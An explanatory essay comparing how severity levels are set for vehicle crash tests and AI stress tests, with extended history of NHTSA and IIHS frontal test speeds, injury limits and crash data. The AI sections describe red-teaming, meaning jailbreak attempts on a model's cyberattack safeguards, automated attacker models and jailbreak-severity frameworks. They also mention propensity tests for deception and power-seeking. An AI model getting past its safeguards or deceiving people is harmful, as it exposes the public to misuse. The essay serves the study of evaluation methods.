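# Setting severity levels for AI stress tests: lessons from vehicle crash tests

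## What crash tests and AI stress tests measure

In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier, usually with instrumented dummies in the seats, to learn how well the car would protect people in a real crash. An AI stress test puts an AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, under deliberately hard conditions to see whether it fails or what harm it could enable. American regulators, carmakers and insurers have argued about crash tests since the 1960s, while AI companies and governments have stress-tested models for only a few years.

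Designers of crash tests and AI stress tests must decide how severe to make them. A car can hit a wall at 5 mph, where almost any car protects its occupants, or at 100 mph, where almost none does, and physics doesn't determine which speed in between is right. Attacks on a model have no natural stopping point either, so the result depends partly on when the tester chooses to stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. A tester who stopped early would have failed the older model and passed the newer one, even though longer testing would have failed both.

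### The three parts of test severity

A test's severity, or how demanding it is, depends on the conditions, who or what is exposed to them, and the result that counts as passing. People tend to quote only the conditions, usually as a single number such as a speed or a count of hours, but the other two parts can matter just as much.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) to give buyers star ratings. In the program's frontal crash test, the car hits a rigid wall with its whole front at 35 mph. When NHTSA tested a 2005 Toyota Corolla this way, the test report compared the dummies' readings with a head injury limit of 1,000 and a chest acceleration limit of 60 g, or 60 times gravity. The driver dummy's readings were 374 and 38 g. In 2008 NHTSA announced that it would keep the 35 mph crash but change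 the dummies and the injury criteria. A later NHTSA report on a 35 mph crash lists a head injury limit of 700 and limits on chest compression of 63 mm for the driver dummy and 52 mm for the passenger dummy, which represents a smaller person. The newer head score covers a shorter time, so 700 is not simply 30% stricter than 1,000. A car that did well on the old test could still do badly on the new one at the same speed, because the dummies and the limits had changed.

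A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an example of an AI stress test. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks many requests that could help with cyberattacks, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours, trying to make it reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws.

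The number of times Fable failed in the same 74 hours of work depends on what counts as a failure. The count is zero if Fable alone must produce a complete working attack, four if material from Fable only has to end up in a working attack that a second, weaker model helped to finish, and eleven if every candidate break the testers reported is included.

The version of the model under test matters too. With all safeguards off, the same underlying model wrote full working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on a different task, involving the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the safeguards, but testing "the model" is clearly different from testing "the product". Changing the test conditions can have a smaller effect. On a benchmark called ExploitBench, the average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 when Anthropic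 added an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early.

### What happens to a person in a crash

In a crash, people are hurt mostly when, still moving, they hit the inside of the car. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, traces the name for this, the "second collision", to a 1962 paper by the public health physicians James Goddard and William Haddon. Ten years earlier, the crash researcher Hugh De Haven had made much the same point, comparing the way people rode in cars to shipping fragile valuables loose in a container. This is why a crash test needs dummies, and why the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008), the US legal minimum for protecting occupants in frontal crashes, sets requirements for the forces and accelerations that a dummy undergoes.

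How violent a crash is depends heavily on speed, because a moving car's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 mph quadruples the energy, according to *Student Discussion* (2019), a school worksheet from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own crash tests. Even going from 30 to 35 mph increases the energy by 36%, because (35/30)² is about 1.36.

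The energy of a crash test depends on mass as well as speed. In 2021 IIHS made its side-impact test harder by raising the speed of the moving barrier from 31 to 37 mph and its weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds. Together those changes increased the energy by 82%. In a frontal test the car itself hits the wall, so a heavier car crashes with more energy at the same speed. IIHS therefore warns buyers against comparing frontal ratings across weight classes.

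Travel speed is still a poor guide to what the occupants go through. Crash researchers prefer delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. A driver who is doing 60 mph and brakes to 30 before hitting a wall has a delta-V of about 30, since the braking happened before the crash. When two vehicles collide head-on and end up moving together, each one's delta-V is the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass:

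ΔV₁ = (v₁ + v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

If two identical cars collide head-on at 40 mph each, both have a delta-V, or velocity change, of 40 mph. If one weighs twice as much as the other, at the same speeds, the lighter car's delta-V is about 53 mph and the heavier one's about 27 mph. Against a rigid wall, delta-V is roughly the test speed, plus a little for the rebound. NHTSA (2000) reported that airbags had saved lives mostly in crashes with a delta-V above 20 mph.

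Delta-V doesn't measure how quickly the velocity changes. A car that goes from 35 mph to zero in a tenth of a second decelerates at about 16 g on average. If the stop takes 0.15 seconds, the average falls below 11 g. Engineers call the record of deceleration over time the crash pulse, and the front of a car is designed to crumple to lengthen it. Hollowell, Gabler and colleagues (1998), in *Review of Potential Test Procedures for FMVSS No. 208*, distinguished "stiff" pulses from "soft" ones, which last longer and have lower peaks. In the first 50 to 60 milliseconds, by which time occupants are starting to meet the airbag, a soft pulse changed the occupant's velocity by only about half as much as a stiff one.

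Even when the pulse is gentle, a crash can injure people by pushing parts of the car into the space where they sit. Hollowell and colleagues found a substantially higher probability of injury when this intrusion exceeded 15 cm. The usual fixes for the two problems conflict, because softening the front of a car improves the pulse while stiffening the structure reduces intrusion. The best designs do both, with a soft front and a strong cage around the occupants, but a carmaker facing only one kind of test has less reason to get both right.

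This makes it hard to rank crash tests on a single scale. In a rigid barrier test, the whole front of the car hits a wall, which gives a stiff pulse and usually little intrusion. In an offset test, only part of the front hits the barrier, so less of the structure absorbs the energy and intrusion is more likely. IIHS, whose main offset test runs at 40 mph with 40% of the car's width hitting the barrier, says that offset tests demand more of the structure and full-width tests demand more of the belts and airbags. A 40 mph offset test therefore can't be called simply harder or easier than a 35 mph full-width test. Even among tests of the same kind, the faster one isn't always harder. NHTSA's moving-barrier side test runs at about 39 mph, faster than the IIHS one, but IIHS considers it easier on the car because its low barrier pushes against the strong bottom of the door frame. IIHS is comparing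 a rival test with its own, though the geometry supports its view.

### Three programmes and one injury scale

Three kinds of programme test cars in the United States, and a bad result means something different in each.

Standard 208 is a legal minimum. Manufacturers certify their own cars and may not sell any that don't meet it. Its tests cover more than one kind of crash. Under the rule NHTSA issued in 2000, cars must protect unbelted dummies the size of an average man and a small woman in a rigid barrier crash at 20 to 25 mph. The NCAP crash is faster, but its dummies wear belts.

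NCAP, a government rating that began in 1979, gives cars one to five stars. *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained that NHTSA ran the NCAP frontal and side crashes 5 mph faster than the legal tests they were based on, to make the differences between cars easier to see. A car with few stars can still be sold, and the pressure on its maker comes from buyers.

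IIHS, which is funded by more than 100 car insurers and insurance associations (Jones, 2022, *Crash Science in the Classroom*), rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. For frontal crashes, its engineers look at the dummies' readings, how the dummies moved and how far the structure gave way, so a car can lose marks for intrusion even if the dummy's readings indicate little injury.

Doctors and engineers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale to grade each crash injury by its threat to life: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 usually unsurvivable. Since a person in a crash often has several injuries, researchers record the grade of the worst one as the maximum, or MAIS. MAIS 3+ means the worst injury was at least serious, and MAIS 4+ means it was at least severe. A crash dummy provides only sensor readings, which researchers convert into the probability that a living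 person would have suffered an injury of a given grade. Any limit on a dummy's head or chest readings therefore reflects a judgement about how much risk to accept.

### What AI evaluations measure

AI evaluations also come in three kinds, but here the kinds differ in what they measure more than in who runs them.

Capability evaluations measure what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophers: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". So a model may have a capability and not show it, because it refuses or because the tester asked badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is concerned with capabilities that could endanger the public, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. Developers compare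 a new model with an older one they already judged safe, check whether it can do the step that holds would-be attackers back, or simulate much of an attack from end to end, for instance by giving novices the task with and without the model's help.

A severe crash test puts the car under harsh conditions, whereas a severe capability test makes it easier for the model to succeed by giving it plenty of time and good tools and removing refusals. Under less favorable conditions, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic ran its cyberattack benchmarks on Mythos with the safeguards off for a similar reason. It wanted to know what the underlying model could do.

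Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all run both capability and propensity benchmarks on their own models. Typical subjects include deception and how a model answers people in distress. Anthropic has tested its Claude models on single messages about suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally gives the model). Leaving out those instructions shows the model's own tendencies more clearly, but it also makes the test slightly different from what users encounter.

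OpenAI ran comparable tests on ChatGPT in 2025, using other models to grade whether each answer broke its policies. On the mental health set, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% for the August version to 93% for the October version. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 27% applies only to that set of conversations and does not show how often ChatGPT failed distressed users in ordinary use.

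Safeguard evaluations measure whether a system's protections hold when someone tries to get past them. These protections include the model's training to refuse and separate filters, called classifiers, that screen inputs and outputs. The 74 hours of attacks on Fable were a test of this kind. Anthropic also runs an automated version in which a second model plays the attacker. The attacker gets 400 calls to the target, sees when a request has been blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Evaluations can also measure the cost of a successful attack. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

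Of the three, safeguard tests are most like crash tests, since both apply a chosen level of stress to a protective system and check whether it still works. The results of one kind of evaluation can't replace those of another, because how capable a model is of harm doesn't determine how well it is guarded.

### A severe test and a severe harm

Car researchers measure the violence of a crash with delta-V and the resulting injuries with the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Using separate scales lets them record cases where people walk away from violent crashes or die in mild ones.

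Writers on AI often use "severity" for both the harm and the test. The Frontier Model Forum writes of "high-severity harms", and OpenAI, describing its GPT-6 Astra model, of "high-severity scenarios". Both phrases describe what could go wrong and don't indicate how hard anyone tested. A test for a catastrophic harm can be mild, such as asking a model one blunt question about making a pathogen, and spending a week trying to get a rude joke out of it would be a severe test for a trivial harm.

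The two meanings of severity are hardest to separate for jailbreaks. Anthropic observed in 2026 that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it proposed one. Its framework considers how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The added ability and the range of tasks concern harm. Ease of discovery is closer to test severity, because a mild test will find a jailbreak that anyone could stumble on, while an obscure one may take a long and expensive search. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical severity" here describes the jailbreak rather than the test, and a ten-minute search could have produced the same finding, so how reassuring it is depends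 on how hard people looked.

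## How crash test speeds and injury limits were chosen

Congress made car safety a federal matter in September 1966 and wanted the first standards by 31 January 1967. In mid-October President Johnson nominated William Haddon, one of the physicians behind the idea of the "second collision", to run the new agency. Haddon had to publish drafts by the end of November to leave time for public comment, and nobody could do new crash research in six weeks. The law required the agency to start from existing standards. These were mostly the ones that the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing office, applied to the cars it bought.

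Safety advocates and carmakers both criticized the standards. According to Albaum, Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had helped bring about the law, complained that the standards merely reflected what the carmakers wanted. William Stieglitz, a safety engineer and early supporter of federal standards, resigned as a consultant to the agency in protest. American carmakers complained that the standards were tougher on them than on foreign companies. Haddon replied to Nader and Stieglitz that the law required "reasonable and practicable" standards and that he had gone as far as existing information allowed.

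Some of that information came from the carmakers. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) found that industry had done all the research behind one of the first standards, which requires steering columns to cushion the driver's chest. But industry research doesn't necessarily lead to a weak standard. *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness* (Hollowell and Hackney) estimated that the steering column standards saved 1,300 lives a year.

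The 1967 version of Standard 208 had no test speed or injury limit. It required seat belts, with shoulder belts for the outer front seats. Congress had wanted standards that set a level of protection and left the design to carmakers, which for Standard 208 would have meant limiting the forces on the body. The agency said that medical and engineering research was not yet good enough to support such a standard.

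### Where 30 mph came from

Three years later, in May 1970, the agency proposed requiring cars to protect people in every seat in a 30 mph crash into a fixed barrier. The protection would have to come from "passive" restraints, such as airbags, which work without the occupant doing anything. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts, so a rule that relied on belts would have left most of them unprotected. The final rule, issued that November, kept the 30 mph speed.

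The National Highway Safety Bureau (1970), which soon became NHTSA, announced the rule by comparing the test to a head-on collision between two identical cars, each traveling at 30 mph. The announcement doesn't explain why the speed was 30 mph rather than 25 or 40, or derive it from data on real crashes. Neither does Albaum's history, which follows the rule through its drafts and hearings.

The Bureau most likely chose 30 mph because it was about the highest speed at which anyone could protect occupants. A few days after the proposal, General Motors told an international conference that its airbags had protected occupants in frontal impacts of 10 to 30 mph, though the head and chest readings were not always tolerable. The Bureau's director, Douglas Toms, expected to raise the speed within a year or two, probably to 40 mph, which suggests that he saw 30 as a starting point. But Standard 208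 stayed at 30 mph for belted dummies until 2007, when NHTSA began to phase in 35 mph.

In June 1970 the Department of Transportation hired three contractors to build experimental cars that would keep injuries low in a 50 mph barrier crash. Carter (1972), who ran NHTSA's vehicle programs, argued in *Passive Protection at 50 Miles Per Hour* that ordinary cars could offer the same protection and that it would be worth the cost. His staff estimated that a stronger front structure and better airbags would add $352 to the price of a car and 306 pounds to its weight. Including the extra running costs, buyers would pay $4.92 billion more for each year's new cars. The changes would prevent 13,300 deaths and 586,000 injuries a year, which the staff valued at $6.9 billion, or 1.4 times the cost.

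That ratio depended heavily on how the staff valued injuries. They valued preventing a death at $200,000 and preventing an injury at $7,200. Injuries made up about 60% of the benefit, and preventing deaths alone would not have covered the cost. The word "feasible" also overstated how complete the engineering was. Contractors had crashed cars with modified structures, but Carter's staff relied on computer simulations for the airbags and steering columns. In the simulations, the design protected practically all women drivers at 50 mph, but only about 80% of men in a standard-size car and 60% in a subcompact. Carter expected a better steering column to raise the shares for men to 95% and more than 85%, respectively.

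Still, unlike the 1970 announcement, Carter could show how frontal deaths were spread across crash speeds. Only 38% of them fell below the equivalent of a 30 mph barrier crash. If NHTSA had chosen the speed from those figures alone, it would surely have gone higher, but it was struggling to get even 30 mph accepted. Carmakers unanimously asked it to reconsider the November 1970 rule, and Ford threatened to go to court.

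The choice of a rigid wall is easier to explain than the choice of speed. Carter wrote that researchers used barrier crashes because the tests were repeatable and allowed them to study one car without the complications of a second one that moves and crumples.

Other tests then adopted the 30 mph speed. Hollowell and colleagues listed four more US standards with a 30 mph barrier crash, including those on fuel leaks and windshield mounting. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI) says on its page *What is the basis for the 30-mph frontal-impact requirement of WC19?* that the standards for wheelchairs in vehicles use 30 mph because the federal tests for cars and child seats already did.

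NHTSA gave a much fuller defense of the test in 1998, when Hollowell and colleagues compared it with offset tests, moving barriers and other alternatives. They recommended keeping the rigid barrier because the test was feasible and reproducible and had already led to cars that reduced deaths and injuries. They also reported that the test represented more than 70% of the types of crash pulse in real crashes, but they counted only crashes at up to 30 mph. The figure therefore supports using a rigid wall but has little bearing on how fast the car should hit it.

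### The Citation crashes

When NHTSA started NCAP in the late 1970s, it wanted a speed far enough above 30 mph to show buyers how cars differed. But it also had advice that the test should not be so severe as to eliminate a whole class of vehicles.

To choose a test speed, NHTSA used the 1980 Chevrolet Citation, which it considered one of the safest new cars. Engineers first crashed a Citation into a barrier at 40 mph, and later others at 48 and 35 mph. The limit for the driver dummy's head injury score was 1,000.

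| Speed | Driver's head injury score | Crush of the front end | Firewall pushed back | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 845 | 21.4 in | 8.1 in | Met the limits |
| 40 mph | 1,039 | 29.0 in | 10.8 in | Fuel system failed; parts intruded at the windshield |
| 48 mph | 4,167 | 40.3 in | 21.2 in | Occupant compartment badly distorted |

NHTSA adopted 35 mph as the test speed. At 40 mph, the head injury score was only 4% over the limit, and a repeat test might have scored under it, but the fuel system also failed, which was harder to dismiss. At 48 mph, the firewall, the panel between the engine and the occupants, moved almost twice as far as at 40 mph, and the head injury score was four times as high.

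NHTSA chose a speed at which a car it already thought safe would pass. This ensured that at least one car on sale could pass the test, but it also made the speed depend on a single model and the agency's opinion of it. If NHTSA had started with a worse car, the same reasoning could have led to a lower speed.

The first results showed that 35 mph was a demanding test speed. NHTSA crashed 13 cars at that speed, including the Citation, and only four (three from General Motors and one Dodge) passed for both the driver and the front passenger. The driver's head score averaged 1,099, which is over the limit, and a child dummy in the back seat did much worse. At 40 mph nearly all of the cars would probably have failed, so pass-or-fail results would have been almost useless to buyers, although the underlying scores would still have differed.

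The test also found high head scores in early models from Volvo and Mercedes, which both advertised the safety of their cars. The seat belts let out too much webbing, so the driver dummy's head hit the steering wheel and the passenger dummy's head hit the instrument panel. The 1979 Volvo scored 1,782 for the driver and 1,889 for the passenger. Volvo changed the design, and its 1982 model scored 550 and 381. According to Hollowell and Hackney, the share of cars that met Standard 208's limits in the 35 mph crash rose from under 25% in 1979 to over 60% in 1992.

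### What the pass marks mean

The head injury score is formally the head injury criterion, or HIC. Sensors in the dummy's head record its acceleration a, in g, throughout the crash. Engineers then look for the interval, from time t₁ to time t₂ in seconds, that gives the highest value of

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

with the integral running from t₁ to t₂. The part in square brackets is just the average acceleration over the interval. If a head underwent a steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds, for example, the HIC would be 0.036 × 60^2.5, or about 1,004, slightly over the limit.

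Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it. A head that stops abruptly therefore gets a higher score than one that stops gradually from the same speed, which is why padding and airbags help.

The chest limit was 60 g, not counting peaks shorter than 3 milliseconds. Standard 208 also limited the load on each thigh. The early record contains as little about how these limits were chosen as about how the speed was. Albaum notes that the November 1970 rule made some injury limits stricter "without explanation", three months after General Motors had asked the agency to revise its figures for what a human body can tolerate. The agency admitted that its dummies might not give fully repeatable results, but said they were the best available.

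A single limit gives the impression that people are safe just below it and hurt just above it. Real bodies vary, so researchers use injury risk curves, which they fit mostly to tests on human cadavers, to estimate the probability of injury at each reading. One NHTSA curve for severe chest injury (grade 4 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale) is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(4.3425 − 0.063x))

where x is the chest acceleration in g. At the limit of 60 g, 0.063 × 60 is 3.78, which leaves 0.5625 in the exponent. Since exp(0.5625) is about 1.755, p is 1 / 2.755, or about 36%. A car could therefore pass with a reading that implies more than a one in three chance of a severe chest injury. To get the risk down to 10%, NHTSA would have had to set the limit at about 34 g.

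The risk curve has no jump at 60 g. In 1998 Hollowell and colleagues reported a chest reading of 61.4 g for the passenger dummy in a Dodge Neon, which put the car over the limit. On the curve, that reading corresponds to a 38% risk, only two percentage points more than for a car that just passes. The 38 g reading from the 2005 Corolla's driver dummy corresponds to about 12%. The difference between the Corolla and the Neon matters far more to an occupant than the difference between 59 and 61 g, but under the limit both comparisons come out as one pass and one failure.

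The percentages are uncertain. *The NHTSA FMVSS Cutoff, And How It Compared to a Star Rating* (2022), a post on a car safety blog, puts a car near both the head and chest limits in NCAP's three-star band, meaning a 21 to 35% risk of severe injury. But the curve above gives 36% for the chest alone, so the star ratings must have used a curve that gives a lower risk for the same chest reading. These percentages are better for comparing readings than for predicting how many people will be hurt.

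### The argument over 40 mph

By 2004 the NCAP frontal test no longer distinguished very well between cars. Of the 2003 models NHTSA tested, 88% earned four or five stars for the driver, compared with 30% of 1979 models, according to *Comments on Request for Comments; Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005) by the consumer group Public Citizen. NHTSA had also decided to raise the speed of the belted test in Standard 208 to 35 mph, so the legal minimum and the rating would soon involve the same crash. In October 2004 NHTSA asked for comments on several possible changes to the NCAP test, including raising its speed to 40 mph.

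Public Citizen and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supported the increase. Public Citizen argued that a faster crash would make the differences between cars obvious again, and that a disproportionate share of deaths happened at higher speeds. It also thought carmakers could build cars for the faster test. It pointed out that in 1977 NHTSA's Research Safety Vehicle program had produced cars that protected people in 50 mph frontal crashes and still met the 1985 fuel economy standard.

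General Motors, Ford, Honda, Nissan, a trade association of international carmakers and IIHS all opposed raising the test speed from 35 to 40 mph. They expected carmakers to respond with stiffer cars and more forceful airbags, which would cancel out some of the benefit. A stiff car does more damage to whatever it hits, and a forceful airbag can injure someone who is too close when it inflates. The worry about stiffness has some basis in physics. A car has 31% more kinetic energy at 40 mph than at 35, and if its front end has no more room to crumple, it can absorb the extra energy only by resisting harder.

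Public Citizen agreed that these risks were real but thought NHTSA could regulate them. It said that airbags could inflate less forcefully in slow crashes and that a new standard could limit how dangerous cars were to each other, though no such standard existed yet. It also cited a NHTSA study of almost 100 crash tests in which light trucks with high ratings had crushed 40% more at the front than those with low ratings, so good scores went with softer fronts. This is a fair reply to the claim that stiffness earns a good rating, but NHTSA had run those tests at 35 mph.

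NHTSA could also have made the test harder without changing the speed, for example by halving the injury risk it allowed for five stars, from 10% to 5%. The carmakers who objected disagreed about what would go wrong. DaimlerChrysler expected more aggressive cars and restraints, while Honda expected softer ones that would protect people less well in faster crashes. Their disagreement suggests that nobody could predict very well how a stricter test would change designs.

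In December 2005 NHTSA announced in the Federal Register's *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005) that it would keep the 35 mph speed, the existing dummies and the star ratings. It said the 17 comments contained little data or research and there was "insufficient scientific basis" for any change. It also noted that very few injury crashes were more severe than the existing test, and that many serious injuries happened in much milder crashes.

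Public Citizen and IIHS disagreed about what makes a test speed right. Public Citizen wanted a test that could distinguish good cars from better ones and that covered the crashes in which people died. IIHS was more interested in whether a better score would mean fewer injuries on the road. It told NHTSA that the remaining differences among new cars were unlikely to matter much in real crashes. If so, a faster test would separate cars without giving buyers much useful information. IIHS also defends its own 40 mph offset test as realistic. Teague, in *IIHS*, reported that an IIHS vice president said the institute's test speeds match the median speed of real crashes with severe injuries.

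NHTSA had a reasonable case for waiting, since a mistake could have made cars more dangerous to other people. But it demanded much more evidence for leaving 35 mph than it had needed to adopt that speed in 1979, when three crashes of one car model were enough.

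## How test speeds compare with real crashes

In the argument over 40 mph, NHTSA and Public Citizen both relied on claims about real crashes. Checking those claims requires data on how violent real crashes are, how often each kind happens and how badly people are hurt. Nobody records all of that for every crash, so NHTSA investigates a few thousand a year in detail and estimates the rest.

### Sampling the crashes

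NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. *Crash Investigation Sampling System* (Zhang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) explains how NHTSA selects these crashes in three stages. It first divided the country into 1,784 areas, each a county or group of counties, and used 24 of them in 2017. Within those areas it chose 182 police jurisdictions, of which 168 cooperated. Each week it samples their new crash reports.

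Most crashes are minor, so a simple random sample would contain very few deaths. NHTSA therefore samples serious crashes at a higher rate. Crashes that kill someone in a towed passenger vehicle are about 0.5% of the total, but NHTSA aims to make them 5% of the sample. Crashes that involve only cars at least ten years old and injure nobody are 24% of the total and 6% of the sample. For each crash, investigators study the skid marks and debris, measure the damage to the vehicles and work out which parts of the interior the occupants hit. They also interview victims and read their medical records. This work produced 2,035 usable cases in 2017.

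NHTSA weights each case to estimate national totals. The weight starts as 1 divided by the case's chance of selection, so a crash with a 1 in 100 chance starts out counting as 100 crashes. NHTSA then adjusts the weights for the police forces and vehicles it couldn't get access to, and caps the largest ones. If the 2017 sample had exactly matched its targets, each fatal crash would have represented about 94 crashes, and each injury-free crash of older cars about 3,600.

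A few heavily weighted cases can therefore change a national estimate substantially. Hollowell and colleagues studied 44 drivers with airbags who were seriously injured or killed in crashes like a full-width barrier test. The delta-V was 30 mph or less in 20 of the 44 cases (45%), but after weighting, those 20 represented 73% of the injuries.

### Estimating delta-V from a wreck

By the time investigators see a car, the crash is over, so they usually have to work backwards from the damage. Crushing a car takes energy. In the simplest model, the front of the car acts like a spring with stiffness k, and crushing it by a distance x absorbs ½kx². If the car hit a wall, that energy came from its motion, ½mv², so

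v = x × √(k / m)

Suppose a car crushes by 50 cm in a 35 mph barrier test. If investigators find a car of the same model that hit a wall and crushed by 30 cm, the formula estimates that it hit at 21 mph. When two cars collide, the software adds up the energy both absorbed, calculates the closing speed that would have supplied it, and divides that speed between the cars according to their masses.

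Investigators' programs take more measurements than this, but they still assume that force rises linearly with crush depth. *What should I use to calculate vehicle EES?*, a paper on crash reconstruction, points out that the widely used CRASH3 method also assumes the front of the car is equally stiff all the way across. The method therefore tends to overestimate the energy when only a fifth of the front is hit, and often underestimates it when the car hits something narrow.

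NHTSA's investigators have also used standard stiffness values for broad classes of vehicle instead of a value for each model. Because the estimated speed varies with the square root of the stiffness, a stiffness value half the true one makes the speed estimate 29% too low.

Many crashes have no delta-V estimate. Hollowell and colleagues found the estimate missing in about half of their cases and doubled their counts to compensate. This is reasonable only if the crashes without estimates were about as severe as the rest.

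### Running the software on crash tests

IIHS could check the software because it had hundreds of wrecked cars whose crash speeds it knew. In *How the 64.4km/h (40mi/h) Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Test Relates to…*, Aylor, Nolan and colleagues measured the damage to 232 vehicles from IIHS's 40 mph offset test, as an investigator would. They then entered the measurements into SMASH, the program NHTSA had been using since 1997.

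The average estimate was 44 km/h (27 mph), 32% below the speed at which the vehicles hit the barrier. A small part of that gap reflects a real difference, because a car in an offset test rotates and doesn't come to a complete stop when the crushing ends. With rotation accounted for, the estimates were still about 28% too low.

SMASH's estimates ranged from 27 to 74 km/h (17 to 46 mph), though every vehicle went through the same test. The 1996 Toyota Previa and 1996 Mazda MPV weighed about the same and were in the same SMASH stiffness class, but the estimates were 47 km/h for the Previa and 72 km/h for the MPV. In the spring model, the estimate is proportional to the crush, so the MPV must have crushed about 50% further than the Previa, which must have been more than twice as stiff.

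Aylor and colleagues compared the tests with real offset crashes from 1997 to 2004. Because the software's estimates run low, they compared its estimates for real crashes with its average estimate for the tests, 44 km/h, rather than with the true test speed of 40 mph (64 km/h). Just under 80% of serious or worse injuries and just over 60% of deaths happened in crashes with estimates at or below 44 km/h.

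This accounts for the average error, as long as the software is about as far off for real crashes as for tests, but not for how much the error varies between models. Aylor and colleagues acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about which real crashes most resemble the test, but argued that 232 tests were enough for a good estimate of its general severity. That seems right for the average vehicle, but it isn't for a single model, since someone who had only the Previa and the MPV could have placed the same test at either 29 or 45 mph. The 80% is the share of serious injuries that happened in crashes no more violent than the test by this measure, not the share that a car with a good rating would prevent.

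### How many people, and how much risk

The number of injuries at a given speed depends on how many people crash at that speed as well as on how dangerous it is:

injuries in a speed band = people exposed × risk per person

NHTSA's older sampling system, weighted to national totals, gives 9,680,020 belted people in frontal towaway crashes from 1994 to 2015. Of these, 27,045 died or had a severe injury (MAIS 4+), a risk of 0.28%. The next table breaks these totals down by estimated delta-V. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

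| Delta-V | Share of people exposed | Risk of severe injury or death | Share of severe injuries and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 mph | about 89% | about 0.09% | 29.4% |
| 20–25 mph | about 7% | 0.64% | 16.6% |
| 25–30 mph | about 2% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| 30–35 mph | about 0.7% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 35–40 mph | 0.33% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| 40 mph or more | about 0.3% | about 22% | 24.8% |

NCAP's 35 mph barrier test belongs in the 35–40 mph band because the car rebounds at roughly a tenth of its impact speed, which makes its delta-V about 39 mph. That band contained 0.33% of the people, or about 31,900. At a risk of 7.3%, about 2,300 of them were severely injured or killed, or 8.6% of everyone severely injured or killed across all bands.

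A person in this band was about 80 times as likely to be severely injured as a person in a crash below 20 mph. But crashes below 20 mph involved about 270 times as many people, so they produced more than three times as many severe injuries. About half of all severe injuries and deaths happened at or below 26 mph.

The 35 mph barrier test can look extreme or ordinary, depending on whether it is compared with all crashes or only fatal ones. It resembles the crashes of about one in 300 people. Yet Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, wrote that the test produces a velocity change close to the average in fatal frontal crashes. The two comparisons differ because fatal crashes are a tiny and unusually violent share of all crashes.

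These figures are approximate. The standard error on the 7.3% risk is 3.2 percentage points, so the band could easily have had 40% more or fewer severe injuries. The 39 mph is also a physical delta-V, whereas most of the crashes in the table have only a software estimate. Gabler, Hampton and Hinch (2004) compared a later version of the program with the crash recorders in General Motors cars whose airbags had gone off, and found that its estimates were about 20% too low. With the same error, its estimate for an NCAP car would be about 31 mph. The test would then move down a band, and the share of severe injuries that occurred in crashes milder than the test would fall from nearly three quarters to a little under 60%.

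### Which test stands for the most crashes

A test also has to resemble real crashes in how the car is hit. In 1998, when NHTSA was deciding which frontal crash test to use in Standard 208, Hollowell and colleagues estimated a "target population" for each candidate test, meaning the drivers whose crashes that test represented.

The researchers started with frontal crashes at a delta-V of up to 30 mph. They doubled the count to account for crashes with no delta-V estimate, which gave 1,194,824 drivers a year. Among drivers with airbags in these crashes, 1.81% were seriously injured or killed, so the researchers expected 21,618 serious or fatal injuries a year once every car had airbags. They then grouped the crashes by which part of the front was hit, whether the crash pulse was stiff or soft, and how far the structure intruded on the occupants, and credited each test with the groups it resembled.

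| Test | Share of drivers in frontal crashes | Share of seriously injured drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving barrier that hits part of the front, on either side | 80% | 73% |
| Rigid wall, hit straight on and at an angle | 55% | 45% |
| Fixed offset barrier, on either side | 35% | 23% |
| Sled test, which imitates a soft pulse without a crash | 28% | 6% |

The kind of crash the sled test imitates accounted for more than a quarter of the drivers but only 6% of the serious injuries, so counting crashes isn't enough. The tests also represented different injuries. Crashes with stiff pulses mostly injured heads and chests, while offset crashes with soft pulses mostly injured legs.

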